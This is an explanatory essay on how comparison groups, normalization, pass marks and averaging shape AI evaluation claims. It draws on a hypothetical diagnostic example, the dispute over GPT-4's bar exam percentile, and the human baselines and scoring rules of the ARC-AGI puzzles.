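# Value choices in AI evaluation scores: comparison groups, normalization, pass marks and averaging

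## How a raw result becomes a claim, and where values enter

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how often it causes harm. The raw result is a list of right and wrong answers, or a count of crashes. Developers, regulators and journalists turn these results into claims such as "better than most lawyers" or "safer than a human driver". To do so, somebody decides whom to compare the system with, what scale to use, where to set the pass mark and how much each part of the test counts. For example, the bar exam percentile in the 2023 headlines about GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, depended on which test-takers it was compared with.

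People rarely notice these decisions because the output is a number. Abdu and Jacobs argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026) that evaluation metrics sound technical and objective but stand for loosely specified social goals. They add that the companies selling AI systems also design and promote many of the tests.

### The four choices

A benchmark is a standard test on which developers compare systems. The evaluator runs the system on each item, checks each answer against a label and averages the results. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, that average estimates how the system would do on new cases of the same kind when the items are independent draws from one population, there are enough of them, and the developer has not trained the system on them. Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. They write this as M ∧ A →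 I, meaning that a measurement M together with assumptions A yields an inference I. For an inference such as "good enough for a clinic", four choices supply many of the assumptions: aggregation, threshold, reference population and normalization.

A hypothetical system picks one of four diagnoses for each of 1,000 patients. It is right for 560 of the 800 patients in group A (70%) and 80 of the 200 in group B (40%).

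Aggregation combines results over tasks, people or groups into one figure, and it always assigns weights. Each of the following weightings can reasonably be defended. If every patient counts once, the system scores 64%, which is the chance of a correct diagnosis for the next patient, provided patients arrive in the same mix as in the test. If the two groups count equally, it scores 55%, and each B patient carries as much weight as four A patients. This suits someone who thinks a group's treatment should not matter less because the group is small. If only the worst-served group counts, the system scores 40%, which is the figure a hospital would look at if it promises a minimum standard to everybody.

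A threshold is the value at which a result changes category, such as the 60% pass mark in the example. A reference population is the group of people or other systems with which the evaluator compares the result. A human baseline is the measured performance of a particular group of people on the same test under stated conditions. In the example, laypeople score 50% and specialists score 68%. The example assumes that each group scores the same on A patients as on B patients, so the weighting doesn't affect these figures.

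| Claim about the system | Every patient counts once (64%) | Groups count equally (55%) | Worst group only (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the 60% mark | True | False | False |
| Beats laypeople (50%) | True | True | False |
| Beats specialists (68%) | False | False | False |

Whether each claim holds depends on how the groups are weighted. If group A gets a share *w* of the weight, the score is 70*w* + 40(1 − *w*). The system passes when *w* is at least two-thirds, beats laypeople when *w* exceeds one-third, and beats specialists only when *w* exceeds about 93%. A vendor who sold it only to clinics treating group A could truthfully report that it scores 70% and beats specialists.

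Normalization rescales a raw result against reference points. The usual formula is

normalized score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference),

which gives 0 at the low reference and 1 at the high one. Guessing among four diagnoses would yield 25%, so with guessing as the low reference and perfection as the high one, 64% becomes 0.52. With laypeople and specialists as the two references it becomes 0.78. With zero and the specialists' score it becomes 0.94, and a press release could speak of "94% of specialist performance". All three describe the same 640 correct diagnoses. On a single test the formula cannot change the order of two systems, since it subtracts the same number from both and divides both by the same positive number. It changes how large a gap looks, and once an evaluator averages several tests, the divisor acts as a weight.

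Another way to rescale a result is to convert it to a percentile, the percentage of the reference population that scored below it (some testers also count ties, or half of them). A percentile can lead to a different conclusion than a comparison with the average. Suppose the specialist baseline came from five people who scored 60, 62, 63, 63 and 92. Their average is 68, so the system's 64 is below average. But the system also beat four of the five, which puts it at the 80th percentile and makes "better than most specialists" true.

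Percentiles are relative scores, so they change when different people sit the test, even if the system's answers stay the same. A fixed standard such as the 60% mark doesn't depend on the other test-takers, and everybody may pass or everybody may fail. A reader therefore needs to know a good deal about the people a relative score compares the system with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. It also asks for a justification if the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure that the developer used for the model. With those details disclosed, the five specialists in the invented example would probably look like a weak comparison group.

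### Why evidence does not fix the pass mark

The scores above come from a sample of 1,000 patients, so they are uncertain. The usual 95% margin of error puts the patient-weighted score between about 61% and 67% and the group-weighted score between about 51% and 59%, so sampling error does not explain why one passes and the other fails. With the same percentages but only 100 patients, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that the system's true patient-weighted accuracy was below the 60% pass mark (on the usual approximation, and with no prior opinion about the system). A clinic would then have to decide whether to accept a system with about an 80% chance of being good enough.

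The test data cannot answer that, and the argument from inductive risk explains why. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) gave the classic version of the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would demand more certainty about the drug, for ethical reasons.

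Two kinds of mistake must be weighed: a false positive wrongly reports that something is present, and a false negative wrongly reports that it is absent. When a test checks whether a diagnostic system is accurate enough, a false positive means certifying a bad system and a false negative means rejecting a good one. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, stresses that on any given test, a stricter standard of proof reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Reducing both requires a better or larger test.

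Let *p* be the probability that the system is good enough, *F* the harm from wrongly certifying it and *N* the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Certifying has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pN*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *N*). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful and 90% if wrongly certifying is nine times as harmful, in which case the system with an 80% chance of being good enough fails. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophy paper on risk scores in criminal justice, makes the general point that the best decision threshold follows from the values that the decision-maker gives to true and false positives and negatives.

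*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from AI safety testing, where evaluators send a model hostile prompts and count harmful replies. Suppose the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A run of 138 prompts with no harmful reply shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of two, while a factor of ten takes 458 prompts. A developer with 300 replies, none of them harmful, would therefore meet the twofold standard of proof but not the tenfold one. Kaur treats the choice of factor as a matter for decision theory, as Rudner's argument would suggest.

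Douglas extended the argument to stages of research well before the final conclusion. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and the three readings produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on some slides and decided those by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will tend to understate the danger, and calling them all malignant will tend to have the opposite effect. AI test sets can also contain borderline cases, and someone has to decide how to label them before there is a score to report.

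### Jeffrey's reply, and a real pass mark

The main reply to Rudner came three years later, in Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey denied that scientists accept or reject hypotheses at all, and argued that their job is to assign probabilities. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus. An error has different consequences for a physician about to inoculate a child and a veterinarian about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict of "accepted" can serve both. Adopting the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each decide whether to use the vaccine.

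Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that reporting the probability as *p* already means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He acknowledged that his view still lacked, among other things, a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability. He also conceded that textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a degree of confirmation.

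Douglas reported in 2000 that American regulators set the acceptable lifetime cancer risk from chemicals that damage DNA at 1 in 1,000,000. Part of Jeffrey's division of labour works well with this published pass mark. A toxicologist can report a risk of 3 in 1,000,000, and the agency can fail the chemical on its own authority. The mark is visibly a public decision about how much cancer to tolerate (about 300 cases if 300 million people all ran a risk of 1 in 1,000,000), rather than a laboratory finding.

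The estimate on the other side of the comparison depends more on disputed assumptions. The dioxin study used 50 female rats per dose, too few to detect even a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, let alone one in a million. Any estimate of a risk that small comes from a model of what happens at low doses, and toxicologists disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. According to Douglas, countries that assumed it does permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries, such as the United States, that did not. An exposure ten times the American limit would be well within the limits of the countries that assumed a safe dose.

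A defender of Jeffrey can say that scientists should report this uncertainty too, for instance by giving one estimate with every borderline slide counted as malignant and another with none. That is right in principle, and it is good advice for AI evaluators, who can publish the results for each group, the number of cases and the margin of error, and let readers apply their own weights. But people who receive results often need them in a more finished form. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise policy makers must, for practical reasons, make value judgements in communicating their results. Jeffrey's advice moves part of the value choice to someone with a better claim to make it, but some of it stays with the people who produce the estimate.

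AI safety testing is in any case a long way from following him. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% of them reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates and leave out how severe each failure is. Those benchmarks therefore weight a mild failure the same as a dangerous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly reports that developers of the most advanced models mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safety measures, and seldom through the likelihood and severity of harm.

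### The comparison with IQ tests

Values affect what a test measures, as well as how sure we should be before accepting a claim (inductive risk). People have argued about what intelligence tests measure for a century. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that machine-learning benchmarks share the value-laden structure of IQ tests. Both score performance on standard tasks and often weight those tasks to produce an overall ranking. Both also tend to rely on what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and praises at once. Calling a person or a machine intelligent describes what they can do and also expresses approval.

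They identify three places where values enter. The first is the selection and weighting of tasks. An IQ test may combine up to 15 tasks, from vocabulary to visual puzzles. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averages eight tasks, and a later benchmark, HELM, added toxic language detection because its makers thought it socially important. The second is the choice of evidence that a test is valid. Psychologists defend IQ by showing that it predicts outcomes people care about, such as school results, jobs and health. Benchmark designers likewise choose which outside tasks a score ought to predict. The third is path dependence. British schools once used intelligence tests to sort pupils into longer and shorter courses of study, and unequal schooling can widen the gap that a later test finds. In machine learning, benchmarks on which neural networks do well draw money and researchers towards neural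 networks, and rival methods never receive the same tuning.

Psychologists can extract a common factor, Spearman's *g*, from the correlations among IQ tasks and call it intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that this still leaves people to choose which narrower abilities matter and what to use the number for.

Rudner might have objected to part of this argument. He thought that scientists' choice of which problems to study was weak evidence that values enter science, since a critic can call that choice pre-scientific. The objection has some force against the selection of tasks, but much less against their weighting, because the weights are part of the reported score, and changing them gives the same answers a different score. The comparison with IQ is an argument from analogy and cannot show how much a given choice matters. Finding out whether a particular conclusion would change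 requires arithmetic on particular cases.

### Value choices, errors and reversals

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that once the background choices are settled, only considerations of truth should decide what the results are, so value choices do not make every score a matter of opinion. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a later paper on definitions of human-level AI, describes value-laden assumptions as choices that admit legitimate disagreement, not flaws. A value choice, then, is a choice between defensible options that facts alone do not settle, and it favours some interests, or tolerates some errors, over others.

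An error is something the person who made it would withdraw on learning the facts. Suppose an evaluator rescales the diagnostic system's 64% against guessing, gets 52%, and fails it against the 60% mark. This is an error because the mark was set for raw scores. Rescaled the same way, the mark becomes about 47%, and the system passes. It would also be an error to train the system on the test patients, or to advertise 64% as the expected accuracy at a clinic where half the patients come from group B, since the expected accuracy there is 55%. But if the clinic's manager and a patients' group know all this and still disagree about whether 40% accuracy for group B is acceptable given 55% overall, no further fact about the test will settle their disagreement.

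Defensible choices also differ in their consequences. A reversal occurs when changing only the evaluation choice changes the sign of a result, the ranking of systems, or whether a system passes. If the developer retrains the system and it then passes, that is an improvement rather than a reversal, because the raw outcomes have changed. Moving from patient weights to group weights cuts the system's lead over laypeople from 14 points to 5. The smaller lead is not a reversal, but the same move also turns a pass into a fail, which is a reversal. Judging by the worst group reverses the sign, turning the lead into a 10-point deficit. Rank reverses if we add a second system that is right 60% of the time in both groups. The second system loses to the first by 60% to 64% when every patient counts equally, but wins by 60% to 55% when the groups count equally.

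## GPT-4's bar exam percentile and the choice of test-takers

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and its bar exam score was perhaps the most widely repeated result from the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The report placed this at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, had scored 213, or about the 10th percentile. The comparison group changed as the claim spread. OpenAI wrote of "test takers", while Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* recalled a claim that the model beat 90% of trainee lawyers.

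The exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays and two tasks in which candidates draft a document, such as a memo, from a file of materials. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the simulation, report a score of 297 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), one point lower than OpenAI reported.

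### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, and most states release only pass rates. Until 2019, however, Illinois ran its own, similar exam and published charts that converted scores into percentiles. OpenAI's report explains how it worked out most of its exam percentiles but gives no source for the bar exam percentile. The most likely source is a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which used a chart from "a recent exam administration" to convert the score into a percentile. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that was the February 2019 Illinois exam.

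States hold the exam in July, soon after most law students graduate, and again in February. Many February candidates are there because they failed in July. The Bar Examiner's *Jurisdiction Bar Examination Data* show that repeaters made up 61% of candidates nationally in February 2019 and 23% that July. Those figures count someone who failed in another state as a first-timer. When the exam's makers tracked people across states, they got 69% and 25%. In July 2019, 27% of repeaters passed, compared with 76% of first-timers. The two sittings still differed in Illinois in 2025, where The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026) lists 535 repeaters among 754 candidates in February (71%) and 407 among 2,268 in July (18%).

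This makes February an easy group to beat. On the Illinois charts, the median July candidate scored the equivalent of about 282, and the median February candidate about 264, two points below Illinois's current pass mark of 266. Someone who narrowly passed with 270 would have beaten 58% of the February group.

### The recalculation

In *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) ranked the same score against three other groups.

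| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates, national estimate | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed, national estimate | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among people who passed. That is his value for a score of 300. His results and tables give the 45th for GPT-4's 298.)

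The claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%" holds only in the first row. GPT-4 also did better than most July test-takers and most first-time candidates, but not better than most people who passed. On the written half, it outscored most February test-takers but not most of those in July.

The July figures come straight from an Illinois chart. They need only the assumption that the old Illinois exam and its candidates resemble the Uniform Bar Exam and its candidates. The first-timer figures take more work, because nobody publishes the distribution of first-timers' scores. Martínez assumed that it follows a normal curve. Official data give first-timers a mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Since examiners scale the written half to match, he doubled that to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked out the spread from New York, the state with the most candidates, using

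σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*,

where *x* is New York's pass mark, μ is the mean, and *z* is the point on a standard normal curve with the failing share of first-timers below it. His percentiles imply a standard deviation σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that.

Combining one state's pass rate with a national mean may introduce error, but it matters little here because GPT-4's score is so close to the mean. A standard deviation of 30 would put the score at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would put it at the 60th. An error in the mean would matter more. A mean five points higher would put the score at roughly the 56th percentile and one five points lower at roughly the 67th, but all four figures are well below the 90th.

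For the last row, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of 100 first-time candidates, 62 score below GPT-4 and 38 score above it. Removing the 31 who fail, all of whom scored below GPT-4, leaves 31 of 69 candidates below it, or 45%. If a share *F* of candidates scored below the model and a share *C* failed, the model's percentile among those who passed is (*F* − *C*)/(1 − *C*). This is always lower than *F* unless the model beat everybody or nobody failed, and a person who passes with exactly 270 drops from the 31st percentile to the bottom.

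The result therefore also depends on the pass mark. Alabama and Minnesota pass candidates at 260, and by Martínez's estimates only 22 of 100 first-timers score lower than that. GPT-4 beats 40 of the 78 who pass, or 51%. So GPT-4 scored about as well as a typical person who passed, and the claim that it did "better than most people who pass the bar" is barely true with a pass mark of 260 and false with one of 270.

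GPT-4's 15th-percentile rank on the written half deserves more caution than it usually gets. States generally set no minimum for each half, so a candidate can make up for weak essays with good multiple-choice answers. Martínez had no data on how scores on the two halves correlate, and he removed everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. He admits that this is implausible and expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out on average. But some of the people he removed did pass, with essays worse than GPT-4's, and putting them back would raise its rank. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the halves, the 15th percentile would become roughly the 19th, which is still poor.

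### Doubts about the score itself

All of this assumes that GPT-4's score of 298 is valid. Martínez also questioned the score, and those doubts would remain regardless of the comparison group.

In a replication of the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of questions correctly over 50 runs, against 75.7% in the original. Accuracy depended on the prompt. It was 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half, a difference about as large as the effect of changing the comparison group.

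The written half is weaker evidence. Official graders train for the job, work from a detailed marking guide, and first mark 30 practice essays blind to check that they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues had two members of their team, a law professor and a practising attorney, agree on marks together. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers that state bars publish as "good", but nobody outside the state bars knows what marks those samples received. GPT-4's grade was 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the drafting tasks. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, but say that they marked conservatively and that outside reviewers gave selected answers equal or higher marks.

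Martínez calculated that if official graders had given GPT-4 nine points fewer on the written half, a modest error, its rank on that half would have dropped to the 31st percentile among July candidates, the 24th among first-timers and below the 5th among people who passed. The finding that GPT-4 passed is much less sensitive to grading error. It would have passed even in Arizona, which has the highest pass mark at 273, unless graders had taken more than 25 points off its written score of 140.

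### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts set law students back. They also said they would clear up public misunderstandings in the final version. Reuters noted that the draft was about the overall score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote.

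The footnote counts in their favour, since it was OpenAI that put the "top 10%" claim in its abstract. But neither of their two reasons concerns the February candidates. Discarding high essay marks makes the *score* conservative. A pre-pandemic group may well have been harder to beat than a later one, but the July chart that Martínez used is also pre-pandemic, and it puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile. The final paper, which cites Martínez, emphasizes the claim that GPT-4 scored well above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. None of his criticisms seriously undermines that claim.

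### Which test-takers for which claim

No comparison group is needed to tell whether GPT-4 met the exam standard for a licence, because the states have fixed pass marks and its score of 298 is above all of them. This is the best-supported version of the result, though the least quotable.

Comparing GPT-4 with candidates requires choosing a group, and reasonable people can disagree about which one. July candidates are everyone who takes the exam at the main sitting, including people on their second or third attempt. Martínez prefers first-timers because people who fail and try again are otherwise counted more than once. But repeaters are candidates too, and a developer who wants to know how a model compares with the people taking the exam has no reason to leave them out. The choice changes GPT-4's percentile by six points and doesn't reverse any conclusion.

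People who passed the exam are a better proxy for lawyers than all candidates are, but still an imperfect one, because they took it at the start of their careers. Candidates also gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high rank among them means less than a high rank on a test that selective universities use for admission. Martínez adds that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and that lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions in their work. He therefore gives most weight to the written half, although its marks are the less reliable of the two. No row of the table would help a client much in deciding whether to trust GPT-4 with a contract.

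The choice of February is harder to defend. It could have been a value choice if somebody had argued for it. A tutor who coaches people after a failed attempt might want that comparison, provided it was labeled "February candidates". But OpenAI wrote "test takers", and February accounted for only 32% of the year's candidates in 2019. The most inclusive reading of "test takers" counts everyone who sat the exam that year, including repeaters. Combining the two Illinois charts in the national proportions gives about the 75th percentile for that group, well short of the 90th. Because February was a poor proxy and the label was misleading, the 15 to 22 points it added are better treated as a mistake than as a difference of values. This holds even though Katz and Bommarito did not withdraw the figure, since they never argued that February candidates were the right group.

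The mistake favoured the interests of OpenAI and of Casetext, a company selling AI to lawyers, where two of the paper's four authors worked. Martínez worried most about people who might rely on the model for legal work it could not do. Too low a figure would also have been risky, because it would have reassured lawyers about a technology that had gone from failing the exam to passing it within one model generation.

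Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have since made a cleaner comparison, with a clearly defined group of test-takers. They gave OpenAI's models the same final exams as their students and graded everyone on one curve. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports grades from A+ to B for the o3 model in 2025 and from A+ to B+ for GPT-5.5 a year later. The professors suggest that AI performance on legal tests may be levelling off, but curved grades are weak evidence of this because they stop at A+ and depend on how good that year's students were.

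### How common the problem is

GPT-4 answered written questions from July 2022 and a practice set of multiple-choice questions. Its 90th percentile came from a chart describing people who had taken a similar exam in February 2019. No group of people took the same test as GPT-4, so the percentile was not, strictly speaking, based on a human baseline.

Evaluators who do collect human results often collect or document them poorly as well. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They used a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting baselines, which they based on research about measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons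 between people and models, although developers often use them to call a model "super-human".

Reporting rules would have exposed the February problem early. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to describe the conditions of the human test, including what resources participants could use, and to report any differences from the test the model took. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. OpenAI's bar exam claim would have met almost none of these requirements, though STREAM did not exist in 2023 and does not cover law. Even for chemical and biological evaluations, developers have been slow to adopt these practices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable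 gaps.

### Google DeepMind's proposed population

Clearer reporting of the comparison group doesn't settle who should be in it. Google DeepMind has proposed a comparison group for testing the broad claim that an AI system has reached human-level general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma.

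Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They restrict it to educated adults because real-world work draws on knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling.

The two aims conflict. The sample includes adults of every age and occupation, even those who left school decades ago, but it excludes children and any adult who did not finish secondary school, which in some countries is most adults. The definition also doesn't specify a country or language, so "representative" could mean representative of the United States or of the world, and those two samples would be very different.

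Leaving out less-educated adults works like leaving out people who failed the bar. Suppose a system outperforms 55% of all adults on some faculty, including the entire 20% who lack the required schooling. Among the remaining adults, it outperforms (55 − 20)/80, or about 44%, which puts it below the median instead of above it. If schooling made no difference to the faculty, as may be roughly true of some kinds of perception, the rank would stay the same. The education requirement therefore tends to make the test harder for AI systems. It also means that "human-level" excludes some humans, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the term is used for.

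The sample also shows little about how a system compares with experts. It suits tasks that need no special training, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, whose makers also tested panels of people. But Burnell and colleagues list legal knowledge as something a memory test might cover, and lawyers make up well under 1% of American adults. A system could reach the 99th percentile of a representative sample on legal questions and still know less law than almost every lawyer. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample would capture the full scope of human ability, and would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

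## The ARC-AGI puzzles and what "100% human" means

Another way to test for human-level AI is to set puzzles that need no schooling, so that almost anybody can serve in the comparison group. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires only counting, symmetry and a sense of what an object is, and knowledge of facts or language doesn't help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and awards prizes to developers who do well on them.

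The foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, a year later. It describes both as 100% solvable by humans. That figure is not an ordinary person's score, though readers who see it beside an AI system's score will probably take it for one.

### Two solvers out of ten

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe how the foundation tested people. It brought 407 members of the public into a conference room for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150 a session, plus $5 for every task they solved. On average each person tried about 33 test grids out of a pool of 1,848. About nine or ten people attempted a typical task, and a task could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. (About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, and at this stage solving one of them was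 enough.)

The 100% therefore describes the tasks. It follows from how the foundation selected them, because it dropped every task with fewer than two solvers from the evaluation sets. This filter is fairly easy to pass. With ten testers, a task that half of people can solve would pass 99% of the time, and one that only a fifth can solve would still pass 62% of the time.

Pooling results also raises the score for machines. In a 2020 contest on the original puzzles, the best program solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one program. Few people would report 49% as the score of the AI systems of 2020.

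The foundation measured human performance differently for the original puzzles. Two people each worked through the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people, although comparing those scores with the later 100% would suggest it is slightly easier. People could often solve the old tasks almost at once, while the new ones took them 2.7 minutes on average.

The average human score on ARC-AGI-2 can be calculated in several ways. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 75% of attempts when every task counts equally, and that they solved 66% of the individual test grids they attempted. Both figures appear to include the public training set, where the foundation put tasks that most testers found easy. The official AI scores come from a harder, semi-private set of 120 tasks. A chart in the paper shows how many people solved each task, and the average for the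 semi-private set looks like about 4.8 people, which is 48% of ten testers or 53% of nine.

This last estimate is rough. It is too high if the chart counts people who solved only part of a task, and too low if fewer people than usual tried the semi-private tasks, which is possible because the number of testers per task ranged from 2 to 10. With seven testers per task, 4.8 solvers would be 69%. The testers may also have been able to solve more tasks than they did. They had limited time and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn more by skipping a hard task and trying the next one.

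### Which models have passed which humans

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% two months later. The best score so far on ARC Prize's official list, *Results*, is GPT-6.2's 95.8% in November 2026.

| Human figure for ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 (52.9%) | Gemini 3 Deep Think (about 85%) | GPT-6.2 (95.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%: tasks with at least two solvers | Below | Below | Below |
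| 75%: success rate, every task counting equally | Below | Above | Above |
| 66%: share of attempted test grids solved | Below | Above | Above |
| 48–53%: estimate for the semi-private set | About level | Above | Above |

Gemini scores below the pooled human figure but above all of the averages. GPT-5.2's result is less clear, because the margin of error on 120 tasks is about nine points either way, so its 52.9% can't be distinguished from the estimate in the last row. The choice of average still matters for cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both score about 61%, which is better than the average tester if the average is 53% and worse if it is 66%.

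The pooled figure does have a principled defence. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On that definition, a system falls short if it can't do a task that some people can, even if other people can't. GPT-6.2 still misses about five of the 120 tasks.

Hardly any individual would score 100%. By every estimate in the table, the average tester is much further from 100% than GPT-6.2 is. The pooled figure is useful for asking whether people can still do anything that machines can't. Judging whether a system does better than a typical person requires an average, or the percentage of adults it outperforms, which Google DeepMind proposes to report. Both approaches are defensible, but a chart that says only "human: 100%" invites readers to take the pooled figure as a typical person's score.

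### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, presses keys or clicks on cells, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), there are 135 games, each with several levels. The foundation published 25 games, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserves 55 for its competition.

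An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The foundation calls this Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the calculation:

1. For each level the system completes, divide the human number of actions by the system's number and square the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking is free. An unfinished level scores zero.
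2. Cap the level score at 115%.
3. Average the levels of a game, weighting each by its number, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1.
4. Cap the game score at the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes four levels out of five can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%.
5. Average the games, each counting equally.

If *h* is the human number of actions and *a* the system's, the score for a completed level is

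*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the value at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.15², or 132%. The official documentation and the paper's description in words both cap the squared score at 115%. The difference affects only how far a very efficient level can make up for a poor one in the same game.

Suppose that on some level the AI system needs 20 actions, the second-best human needed 10 and the median human 16.

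| Human baseline | Squared score | Score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best human (10 actions) | 25% | 50% |
| Median human (16 actions) | 64% | 80% |

A system that takes 20 actions scores 25% against the second-best human and 80% against the median human. Both scores are below 100% because the system took more actions than either person. A system that takes 13 actions scores 59% against the second-best human but hits the 115% cap against the median human. On a single level, the choice of human decides whether the system scores above or below 100% whenever its action count falls between the two human counts.

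Squaring a ratio below 1 cannot raise it to 1 or above, but it can change the ranking of two systems over many levels. Suppose system A completes every level of every game but always takes 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline, while system B matches the baseline in half the games and completes no levels in the others. Without squaring, A scores 67% and B scores 50%. Squaring lowers A's score to 44% and leaves B's at 50%, so B ranks first. Someone who cares most about whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar situation at all would probably prefer A.

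### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median one and raised the cap to 115%.

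ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong one could rule out the shortest route. A lucky player could set a baseline that others couldn't match through skill alone. The foundation had also seen players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because the old cap gave no credit for the surplus. It put the net effect of both changes at about +0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI.

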